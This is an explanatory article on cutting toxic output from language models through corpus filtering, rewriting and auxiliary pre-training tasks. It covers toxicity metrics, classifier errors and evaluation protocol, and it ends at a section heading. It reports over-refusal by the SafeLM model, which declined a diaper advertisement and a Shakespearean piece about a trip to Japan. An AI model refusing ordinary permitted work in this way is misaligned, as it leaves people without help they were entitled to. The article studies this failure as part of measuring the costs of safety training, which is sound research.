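# Reducing toxic output from language models with synthetic data and auxiliary pre-training tasks

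## How language models learn toxic language and where training can change it

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a passage, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Most of the text that language models learn from comes from the public web, where people insult and threaten each other, so the models learn to produce that language too. They can produce it even when the opening is harmless. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) gives the example of "The men started to", which a model might continue with "fight and kill each other".

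### Next-token prediction, pre-training and fine-tuning

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that it predicts real text better. The standard measure of its error is the next-token loss, which Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, write for a text $x$ of $n$ tokens as

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \Pr(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1};\theta)$$

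Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_j$ for the token in position $j$. Each token adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given a 50% probability adds 0.69, and one given 1% adds 4.6. Each training step adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable, with equal weight on every token, whether it is a slur or a preposition.

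Developers first run this procedure on billions to trillions of tokens of text, a stage called pre-training. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of texts, such as good answers to users' questions. Most work on toxicity has intervened during fine-tuning or while the model is generating text. Coalson and colleagues call fine-tuning reactive because it suppresses toxic output after the model has already learned to produce it, and they argue that the learned associations can resurface under adversarial prompts. This concern explains much of the recent interest in changing pre-training itself.

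### What counts as toxic

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, which describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". Jigsaw's free scoring service, Perspective API, launched in 2017 and became the field's standard tool, but it is due to close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

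Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that the last part of the definition has weak empirical support. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds, which suggests that toxic text keeps some readers there. They also point out that the definition requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion, while the people who labelled the service's training data could mark a comment as toxic for either one alone. In practice, a text counts as toxic when a classifier trained on such labels gives it a score above some threshold, usually 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Toxicity in this sense is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity.

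Explicit toxicity is visible in the wording, as slurs, threats or profanity, while implicit toxicity can be expressed without rude words. For example, a statement in the style of ToxiGen, a dataset of 274,000 machine-written sentences about 13 minority groups, claims that most members of a group are poor because they do not value education. *ToxiFrench* (2025) lists several other forms, including the dog-whistle, a coded phrase that only an in-group understands, and "deceptive benevolence", a hateful proposal in a polite and reasonable tone. *Cracking the Code* (2025) notes that detection works well on explicit hate speech, but Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API systematically misses implicit hate speech. A training method that lowers toxicity scores may therefore have removed the swearing but left much of the prejudice.

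Dangerous information is a separate problem from toxic language, since a guide to financial fraud can be polite. Some researchers call both "toxic". In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) apply the word to hate and violence as well as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. Within each category, they separate pages that promote the harm from pages that only discuss it, such as a history of riots.

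Refusing harmful requests is a different behavior from avoiding toxic language. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pre-trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, partly on dialogues in which an assistant declines harmful requests. They report that the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts with which the model complies, fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This rate does not measure how often SafeLM insults anyone. More refusal is also not always better. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes SafeLM refusing to design a diaper advertisement, saying it would not help with anything about children's products. Several of the recent pre-training studies measure this sort of refusal, and their results are not comparable with toxicity scores.

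### How much toxic text a corpus holds

For *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) assembled 339 billion tokens from 15 datasets, cut the documents into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored the samples for toxicity with Perspective API. They found that 73.6% of the samples scored below 0.2 and 4.14%, or about 14 billion tokens, scored 0.5 or more. That share reached 18% in BookCorpus2, a collection of books, and 11% in a set of web stories, but was under 1% in Wikipedia, GitHub and ArXiv.

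Other counts are close to this one. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found that 4.3% of the documents in the training corpus of OpenAI's GPT-2 were toxic, as were 2.1% of those in an open replica of that corpus. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that 3.39% of sentences in BabyLM, a small corpus for low-cost experiments, are toxic or hateful. Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label three million web pages and found rates of 4.1% for Common Crawl, the raw web archive from which many corpora derive, 3.9% for FineWeb and 2.1% for C4. The last two are filtered collections.

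The agreement is partly a coincidence. More than half of the toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found in Common Crawl are sexual content, while hate and violence make up 0.2% to 0.3% of each collection. For readers concerned mainly with hateful text, the relevant figure is about a tenth of the usual 4%.

The 4.14% figure is also somewhat doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters of any input. If that was also true when Prabhumoye and colleagues scored their corpus, each score reflects only about the first hundred words of a sample more than ten times as long. The share of text that the classifiers label toxic is probably on the order of a few per cent, but the data don't support a figure precise to two decimal places.

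### Why a few per cent still shows in the output

Even a low rate of toxicity per text can add up, because a deployed model writes a great many texts. When Surana and colleagues had GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, write one continuation for each prompt, about 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. Evaluations usually draw 25 continuations per prompt and check whether any of them is toxic. If each continuation independently had a 4.2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 would be $1 - 0.958^{25}$, or about 66%. The chance is lower when the risk is concentrated in certain prompts. Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for the same model, using the scoring service as it stood in 2020. The figure for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was 50%, so size alone did not help.

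Context explains much of the rest. The loss trains a model to match the probability of a token given the preceding text, and a corpus average of 4% can hide contexts in which a toxic continuation is likely. The prompts used by Gehman and colleagues often supply such contexts. They drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity and cut each sentence in half, so many of the harmless-looking prompts are the first halves of sentences that became toxic. The innocuous prompts that led every model to produce toxic text tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". The 48% figure therefore overstates the toxicity an ordinary user would encounter.

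Newer base models depend on context in the same way. Mendu and colleagues tested six of them, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on openings taken from web pages. When the opening was toxic, the models continued it with toxic text 76% of the time. When it was safe, they did so just under 10% of the time across all the study's categories of harm, and about 1% of the time for hate and violence.

None of this proves that a larger toxic share of the corpus causes more toxic output. The comparisons from 2020 suggested that it does, since GPT-1, which was trained on a fairly toxic collection of books, wrote more toxic text without a prompt than GPT-2 did. But those models also differed in other ways. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with a controlled experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text and added posts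 from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in steps from 0% to 25% of the corpus. On a scale from 0 to 100, the toxicity of the output on RealToxicityPrompts rose from 31 without 4chan to 46 when 4chan made up 10% of the corpus.

The toxicity of the model trained without 4chan data was still far from zero. C4 is cleaner than the raw web, but if 0.3% of it is hateful or violent, the rate that Mendu and colleagues report, about 60 million of the model's 20 billion training tokens would come from such pages. The prompts also make toxic continuations more likely, and the classifier makes mistakes. The experiment does not separate these causes.

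*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* measured how removing toxic text from the training corpus affects social bias, rather than toxicity, in very small language models. Removing the toxic sentences, which made up 3.39% of the corpus, significantly reduced the models' bias. Removing the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce bias as much, so the effect evidently depended on what the removed sentences contained and not just on how much text was removed.

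### Where developers can intervene

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups most existing methods into continued training, constraints on generation, safety prompts and direct edits to a model's parameters, all of which start from a finished base model. The paper's own method starts earlier, by rewriting the corpus, and several others from the past few years also start before the base model is finished. The table orders the main options by when they take effect.

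| Intervention | When | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Before training | Remove documents or passages that score as toxic |
| Rewrite | Before training | Have a model rephrase toxic passages and keep the rest of their meaning |
| Replace | Before training | Put synthetic text, such as explanations or refusals, in the place of harmful text |
| Label | During pre-training | Mark text with its toxicity level, then supply the non-toxic mark when the model is in use |
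| Penalise | During pre-training or fine-tuning | Add a term to the loss that makes selected toxic tokens less probable |
| Fine-tune afterwards | After pre-training | Train the base model further on non-toxic or corrective text |
| Steer while generating | In use | Leave the parameters alone and adjust the token probabilities at each step |

Several of these rows involve an *auxiliary pre-training task*, which is anything a model must learn in pre-training besides predicting ordinary text. The term covers two different mechanisms. In the first, developers add text for the model to predict. Prabhumoye and colleagues put notes such as "This is a non-toxic post" in front of samples, and Maini and colleagues added refusal dialogues and tags that flag harmful passages. This changes the training text but not the form of the loss given above.

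Alternatively, developers can add a term to the loss. Coalson and colleagues leave the corpus unchanged, select up to 2% of its tokens as most responsible for toxic output, and reverse the sign of those tokens' contribution to the loss, so that training lowers their probability. Filtering and plain rewriting add neither kind of task, because the model still only predicts ordinary text.

Steering during generation leaves the main model unchanged, and later experiments use it as a standard comparison. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) runs two fine-tuned models beside the main one, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. It raises or lowers each candidate token's score according to the difference between the scores these two models give it. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses one small model to rate the text that each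 of the most likely next tokens would produce, and shifts probability towards the better-rated tokens. Deng and Raffel estimate that on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, DExperts multiplies the computation needed for generation by 3.0 and reward-augmented decoding multiplies it by 3.4. On a model with 65 billion parameters, they estimate that the two methods add only 2% and 3% respectively, because the helper models stay small.

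## Measuring toxicity and the price of reducing it

To compare these interventions, researchers have to measure how much toxic text a model writes before and after the change, and how else the change affected the model. Most researchers measure toxicity with the procedure that Gehman and colleagues introduced with RealToxicityPrompts in 2020. The procedure is easy to run, but the result depends heavily on a few settings and on a classifier that makes mistakes.

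### From prompts to a score

The researcher chooses a set of prompts and has the model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Most studies use nucleus sampling with a setting of 0.9, which means that at each step the model picks at random from the smallest set of likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. A toxicity classifier then gives every continuation a score from 0 to 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, the two standard summaries are

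$$\mathrm{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\le 25} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{j\le 25} s_{ij} > 0.5\right]$$

Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the average of the worst scores for each prompt. Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. If the worst scores for three prompts are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, EMT is 0.5 and TP is one third. If further training lowers the 0.9 to 0.6, EMT falls to 0.4 and TP does not change. For GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, Gehman and colleagues measured an EMT of 0.51 and a TP of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, and an EMT of 0.75 and a TP of 0.88 on toxic ones.

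Both summaries depend only on the most toxic continuation, so they rise with the number of continuations sampled. If each continuation independently has only a 2% chance of scoring above 0.5, TP over 25 continuations is $1 - 0.98^{25}$, or about 0.40. The threshold affects TP as much. The table assumes a hypothetical model where 5% of continuations score above 0.3, 2% above 0.5 and 1% above 0.7.

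| Threshold | TP, 1 continuation | TP, 5 | TP, 25 | TP, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.63 |

Studies differ in these settings. HELM, a public benchmark for comparing language models, draws five continuations per prompt. Gehman and colleagues write that they drew only ten for PPLM, a method that adjusts a model's internal activations as it generates text, because each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. They report a TP of 0.17 for PPLM and 0.48 for plain GPT-2. Their results table lists 25 continuations for every method, so they may have corrected for the difference. If they did not, PPLM's TP over 25 continuations would be about 0.37 under the independence assumption, and its advantage over GPT-2 would shrink by roughly two thirds.

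TP also depends on how the toxic texts are spread over the prompts. If 2% of prompts always led to toxic text and the others never did, 2% of continuations would still be toxic, but TP would be 0.02 instead of 0.40. HELM's main measure, the *toxic fraction*, avoids both problems because it is the share of all continuations that score as toxic. It gives less information about the worst case, so it is best reported with TP.

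### What RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen contain

RealToxicityPrompts has about 100,000 prompts, averaging 12 tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. About 22,000 of them scored as toxic in 2020 and 77,000 did not. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API to sort the sentences into toxicity bands, so the collection reflects how that classifier scores toxicity. Politely worded prejudice would probably have been scored as harmless. The prompts are fragments of English web prose, so the benchmark is of little use for judging toxicity in conversations or other languages.

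*ToxiGen* covers prejudice expressed in polite language. For each minority group, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) collected benign sentences from blogs and news articles, and implicitly toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They had GPT-3 write new statements from random selections of these, added its best responses to the examples and repeated the process. About half of the statements are meant to be toxic, and 98.2% of the whole set contain no profanity or slur.

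About 14,000 statements were generated to be harder for classifiers to judge. Each step of generation combined GPT-3's probability for a word with a toxicity classifier's output, weighted equally. As a result, toxic prompts produced statements that the classifier tended to label as benign, and benign prompts produced statements that it tended to label as toxic.

ToxiGen's labels are noisy because a statement is labeled toxic if the examples shown to GPT-3 were toxic. Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate a sample. For statements that GPT-3 wrote without the classifier, the raters agreed with 95.2% of the benign labels but only 67.7% of the toxic ones. For statements written with the classifier, they agreed with 40.3% of the toxic labels. The 13 groups reflect a US perspective, and the statements average only about 90 characters.

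Researchers can also use the statements as prompts. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) used 940 of them this way and scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open classifier. However, prompts about implicit prejudice are of limited help if the classifier detects mainly rude words.

### Testing base models with harmful completions

Most safety benchmarks consist of requests, such as for instructions to commit a crime. A base model has not been trained to answer requests, so a bad answer may result only from the unfamiliar format. Maini and colleagues therefore rewrote existing harmful requests as the openings of texts and counted how often a model completed them harmfully. The attack success rate (ASR) was 44% for their ordinary base model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and 11% for the one they had pre-trained for safety.

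The gap in ASR between the two models depends on the stage of training. Both ASRs were near zero after the models had learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, but they diverged again after *benign fine-tuning* on school mathematics problems. The widely quoted fall from 38.8% to 8.4% appears to come from this last stage, since the paper's ablations report that the model trained on raw data had an ASR of 38.8% after the mathematics training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same completion test and measures safety at all three stages.

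ASRs can be meaningfully compared only within a study, even when different studies use the same prompts. *Beyond Safe Data* reports 9.89% for its ordinary base model on this test, less than a quarter of what Maini and colleagues found for theirs. Its two methods reduced the figure to 2.92% and 1.01%, but both reductions are smaller than the difference between the two studies' baselines. ASR also measures harmful content rather than toxic language, and a model could comply with every request in civil language.

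### What the classifiers get wrong

Jigsaw trained Perspective API on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It also released about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform for a public competition, and Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data. Language models' continuations are often fragments without context, and classifiers are less accurate on them. Gehman and colleagues compared their own judgments with Perspective API's and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, but 80% on 100 texts generated by GPT-2.

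The 20-token limit adds errors of its own, because it can cut a harmless word short and leave a rude one. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. With 20-token continuations, strong filtering of the training corpus lowered TP on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.17, a 61% reduction. When they allowed 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, the same filter lowered it from 0.37 to 0.04, an 89% reduction. Automatic scores also agreed better with human ratings on the longer texts.

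Taking the maximum of 25 scores magnifies the effect of false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, a model that never writes anything toxic will still have a TP of about 0.22.

As Welbl and colleagues explain, the scores express certainty that a text is toxic, not severity, so a text scoring 0.7 may be no more severe than one scoring 0.5. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) gives this as the main reason for having language models rate posts from 1 to 5 instead. A lower EMT therefore does not show that a model's insults have become milder.

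Classifiers are weakest on implicit toxicity. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested two classifiers on three collections of human-written statements. The classifiers ranked a toxic statement above a benign one between 47% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning on ToxiGen raised these rates to between 54% and 71%. Classifiers also tend to overestimate the toxicity of some dialects and of harmless mentions of minority identities.

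Another problem with Perspective API was that Jigsaw kept retraining it, often without telling anyone. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic prompts, down from 21,744, although the text had not changed. When they rescored the outputs of the 37 models on HELM, which was less than six months old, 24 models changed rank on toxic fraction, and one of OpenAI's moved from 35th to 23rd. The EMT of a detoxification method published a few months earlier dropped from 0.33 to 0.24.

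Many papers copied the scores of competing methods from earlier publications and compared them with new scores for their own methods. This favoured the newer method, because later versions of the service usually gave lower scores. Pozzobon and colleagues also found that rescoring only the continuations was not enough, because keeping the 2020 division into toxic and non-toxic prompts produced lower toxicity figures than rescoring the prompts as well.

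### The closure of Perspective API and its replacements

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Of these, 61 evaluated language models with it, 29 filtered pre-training data with it, 50 measured online discourse, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, and 18 were critiques. Jigsaw will close the service at the end of 2026, citing lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to check an old score or give a new text a comparable one. Hartmann and colleagues have published the service's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which at least preserves a fixed reference.

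They find no existing classifier that is an adequate successor. Researchers can download Detoxify and keep using the same version, but it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent. OpenAI's free moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective API did. Developers can also download guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but these take a written policy as part of their input. The definition of toxicity then depends on whoever writes the policy, and published results are reproducible only if the policy is published with them.

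Many researchers now ask a general-purpose language model to judge the text. The reported agreement with people is fairly high:

| Study | Judge | Texts | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) | GPT-4o-mini | 400 items from a test of model safety in Singapore's languages | 93.25% |
| *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) | A language model | 7,838 existing samples; 900 texts by newer models | 86.4%; 87.6% |
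| *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) | GPT-5.4-mini | Social media posts | κ = 0.72 |

Percentages like these can flatter a judge. If 90% of texts are harmless, two raters who label at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's κ of 0.72, the highest among the detectors in the study, means that it achieved 72% of the possible improvement over chance.

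Language models have a clearer advantage over older classifiers in rating toxicity than in detecting hate speech. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, the language-model judge had almost the same accuracy on the existing samples as TweetHate, an older hate-speech detector. The judge found 92% of the hateful texts, but 18% of the texts it flagged were not hateful according to the human labels. For toxicity ratings, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that Detoxify and Perspective API underrated toxicity much more than language models did. Detailed instructions brought the models' ratings closer to human ratings, but 67% of the 240 combinations tested, across toxicity and sentiment, still differed significantly from the human ratings.

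A language model is probably the best automatic judge available now, particularly for implicit toxicity. But a judge that runs on a company's servers can change or disappear just as Perspective API did. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with downloadable weights and a fixed version, and ask researchers to publish the judge's settings and instructions.

### Using one classifier to select the data and grade the result

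If a developer removes every document that a classifier flags, trains a model on the rest and tests it with the same classifier, the classifier's errors make the method look more successful than it was. When the classifier misses polite prejudice, the prejudice stays in the corpus, the model learns it, and the test misses it again. When the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences, the filter removes them, the model stops writing such sentences, and its score improves even though no toxic text was removed.

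Hartmann and colleagues find this circularity in much of the field. Researchers used Perspective API to label training data, including the data for DExperts, and later to score the resulting models. Welbl and colleagues avoided the problem in one method by using a separate classifier to reject toxic outputs, but they filtered the corpus with Perspective API because it most closely matched the evaluation target. Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify both to pick the toxic examples that guide their method and to score its output, so a check with a second classifier is essential.

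That second classifier must also be independent. Lu and colleagues used Detoxify for their main results and Perspective API for additional ones, but both tools rely on Jigsaw's data and definition of toxicity, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The same concern applies if one language model writes the synthetic training text and also judges the output.

### Whether high scores still mean toxic text

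Welbl and colleagues used human raters to test how far the scores can be trusted after detoxification. They applied three methods to their 1.4-billion-parameter model, separately and in combination: filtering the training corpus, rejecting outputs that a classifier rated as toxic, and PPLM. All three together reduced TP on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

They then selected 300 continuations from each version of the model, deliberately including many with high scores, and weighted the ratings to correct for this. At least three people from a pool of 49 judged whether each continuation added toxicity to its prompt. Their agreement across all versions of the model was only fair, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

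Model versions with lower average classifier scores also had lower average human ratings, in nearly the same order. But among continuations scoring above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the detoxification became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of the texts the classifier flagged as likely toxic were false positives. The exact rate is uncertain because the version with all three methods produced only three samples in the highest score band.

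A calculation suggests why this happens. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw calibrated its scores on a set of texts that was half toxic and half harmless. In that set, a score of 0.9 is nine times as likely for a toxic text as for a harmless one. If 20% of a model's texts are toxic, about 69% of those scoring 0.9 are toxic. If detoxification reduces the share of toxic texts to 2%, only about 16% of those scoring 0.9 are. Because there is less toxicity to find, mistakes make up more of what the same classifier flags.

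Automatic scores are therefore good evidence of a large improvement over an untreated model, but human ratings are needed to choose between two methods that have both reduced TP to a few per cent.

### Measuring what the model has lost

The most common measure of cost is perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{n}\right)$$

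A model that gives every token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. *Held-out perplexity* is perplexity measured on real text that the model did not train on. In the experiment by Welbl and colleagues, the strongest corpus filter raised it from about 10 to 12 on the least toxic documents and from about 14 to 34 on the toxic ones. Part of the second increase is intended, because a detoxified model ought to assign toxic text a lower probability. The increase on harmless text is entirely unwanted, so the two need separate figures. Over the whole test set, the filtered model had about the same loss as an unfiltered model less than a third its size, with 417 million parameters.

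*Perplexity of the model's own output* is a different quantity with the same name. A second model reads what the first one wrote and measures how predictable it is. This can expose gibberish, but repetitive text is also very predictable. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on text generated to counter toxicity, and used LLaMA2-7B as the reader. In the stronger of their two settings, they found the following:

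| Model | Perplexity of own output | Dist-3 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 17.30 → 10.62 | 0.44 → 0.30 | 34.4% → 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 10.69 → 7.85 | 0.46 → 0.25 | 39.3% → 34.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 8.56 → 7.70 | 0.45 → 0.27 | 41.7% → 36.3% |

All three models improved in perplexity, but the other two columns show that their text became less varied and that they answered fewer questions correctly.

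*Dist-n* is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the text's length. "The dog saw the dog" has three different words out of five, so its Dist-1 is 0.6, while "no no no no no" scores 0.2. Longer texts repeat more words and score lower, so comparisons need texts of equal length. Welbl and colleagues used Dist-n to discard degenerate PPLM outputs before showing the rest to raters, so their quality ratings for PPLM leave out its worst failures.

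*KL divergence* measures how far a model's predictions have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before the change. For a given context, with $p$ for the new model's probabilities and $q$ for the reference model's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{x} p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. If the reference gives two tokens 70% and 30%, and the new model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.09. Both good and bad changes increase the divergence, such as removing a slur or losing a fact. The measure is most informative on harmless text, where the model did not need to change.

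Benchmarks measure abilities more directly. MMLU consists of exam questions with four options, so guessing gives 25%. OPT-6.7B's score fell from 34.4% to 30.2%, which erased almost half of its margin over guessing. LAMBADA tests whether a model can use a long context to predict the last word of a passage. The strongest filter of Welbl and colleagues cut accuracy on it from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the 41.9% of the unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. Human ratings for grammar, clarity and consistency with the prompt changed by at most 4%. Short continuations can evidently read well even when the model has lost a good deal of ability.

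A model trained on little toxic text may also be worse at recognising it, which matters if developers want the model to moderate content or check its own output. Welbl and colleagues trained a simple toxicity detector on the internal representations of each model. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it flags with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 after the strongest filtering.

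Models trained to refuse need a test for *over-refusal*, the rejection of harmless requests. Maini and colleagues took 300 requests from PHTest, a collection of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and had GPT-4o-mini sort the answers into helpful, unhelpful, partly refused and fully refused. They found no decline on this test, though elsewhere in the paper they mention a modest loss of helpfulness. *Beyond Safe Data* gives examples of over-refusal on ordinary requests, such as SafeLM's refusal to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style. A test needs everyday requests as well, because questions that merely sound dangerous do not catch this kind of failure.

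### Weighing toxicity against cost

Nearly every method has a setting for its strength, and stronger settings usually lower toxicity at a higher cost. A single pair of numbers therefore seldom shows which of two methods is better. The usual solution is to look for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that no other model beats. One model beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The figures here are invented:

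| Model | TP | Held-out perplexity | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.48 | 12.0 | Yes |
| A | 0.35 | 12.3 | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 13.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.33 | 14.0 | No |
| D | 0.12 | 17.0 | Yes |

A developer who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose C, because B is less toxic and predicts text better. The choice between A, B and D depends on how much extra perplexity the developer will accept for less toxicity, which the frontier doesn't show. Adding a third measure can change which models are on the frontier. For example, C would be on it too if it had the best accuracy on MMLU.

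Researchers have to vary the settings separately for each model. When Lu and colleagues applied DExperts at one fixed strength, the perplexity of the output rose from 17 to 69 for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), but only from 17 to 26 for OPT-6.7B. A comparison at that strength would make the method look useless on GPT-2 XL and tolerable on OPT-6.7B.

### A minimum protocol for a before-and-after test

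A fair test need not be expensive. These steps deal with the main errors described above:

1. Compare models that differ only in the intervention, with the same architecture, tokenizer and amount of training. If the method adds text or computation, give the comparison model the same amount of ordinary text or computation.
2. Use non-toxic prompts, toxic prompts and prompts about implicit prejudice, and report each group separately. Divide the prompts with current scores, and keep them out of the training data.
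3. Draw 25 continuations per prompt with identical sampling settings. Allow about 100 tokens and trim unfinished sentences, adding a 20-token run if older results matter. With 1,000 prompts, a TP of 0.40 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so small differences need more prompts.
4. Report toxic fraction, TP and EMT, with the threshold and the variation between repeated runs.
5. Score all texts, old and new, with the same fixed version of a classifier that had no part in selecting or writing the training data. Publish the outputs, the scores, the date and any instructions to a judge.
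6. Have at least three people rate a sample from each model without knowing which model wrote it. Include extra high-scoring texts to find false alarms and enough low-scoring ones to find toxicity that the classifier missed, then weight the results accordingly.
7. Measure held-out perplexity on harmless and toxic text separately, along with Dist-n, at least one benchmark of knowledge or reasoning, and the ability to recognise toxicity. If the training included refusals, add a test of over-refusal.
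8. Repeat the test at several strengths of each method and compare the frontiers.

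## Deciding whether to filter toxic text out

Filtering toxic text out of the corpus requires only a word list or a classifier and doesn't change the training procedure. A more complex method therefore needs to outperform a model trained on the filtered corpus, because outperforming one trained on the unfiltered corpus is weak evidence that the added complexity is worthwhile.

### Word lists and classifiers

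The simplest filter is a word list. Work in this area repeatedly uses the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", published by the image company Shutterstock. The creators of C4 dropped every page that contained any word on it. Filtering with a word list is fast and the list is easy to inspect, but this method ignores context, so it removes sex education along with pornography and keeps prejudiced text that contains none of the listed words.

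In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran this list, along with a list of slurs and two classifiers, over Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The wrongly flagged text included a comment praising a drag queen character modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The error rate on ordinary web text is probably lower, because the sample included extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The two students also agreed with each other only moderately (κ = 0.46). The filters missed a good deal of toxic text too, as a guard model put 2,948 sentences that had passed all four filters in its category for toxic and demeaning content. Wrongful removals also affect some groups more than others.

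A classifier scores each text, and the developer removes every text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more toxic text and more harmless text. The share of text removed is a better guide to a filter's strength than its threshold, because the same threshold can remove very different shares in different studies. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed 24% of C4 with Perspective API at a threshold of 0.5, while Prabhumoye and colleagues removed 4% of their samples with the same service and threshold. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without the word-list filter, which explains some of this sixfold difference but probably not all of it.

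Toxicity classifiers seriously misjudge books. Longpre and colleagues found that books had the highest toxicity scores of any source in the Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets, because novels contain profanity and erotic scenes. Books also scored high on text quality. Filtering to keep only high-quality text, defined as text resembling Wikipedia and books, made the resulting models more toxic.

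### Documents, samples and sentences

Developers also have to choose how much text to remove at a time. Removing a whole document because of one toxic passage wastes the rest of it. In a long document, a toxic passage may not raise the document's toxicity score enough to trigger removal. Removing single sentences wastes less text but can leave a document that no longer makes sense.

Prabhumoye and colleagues compared two of these units. Their main filter replaced toxic samples of 2,000 tokens with non-toxic ones. It lowered TP by an average of 17% across models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and by 20% with 8.3 billion parameters. A filter that removed whole documents lowered TP by only 4.6% in a model with 357 million parameters and reduced the model's ability to detect offensive text by 8%. The sample filter improved that ability by 2.5%.

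Prabhumoye and colleagues credit the smaller unit. But the document filter also removed less of the corpus (2.5% against 4.1%) and did not replace what it removed. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most, but it suggests that replacing the removed text is worthwhile.

### How much filtering reduces toxicity

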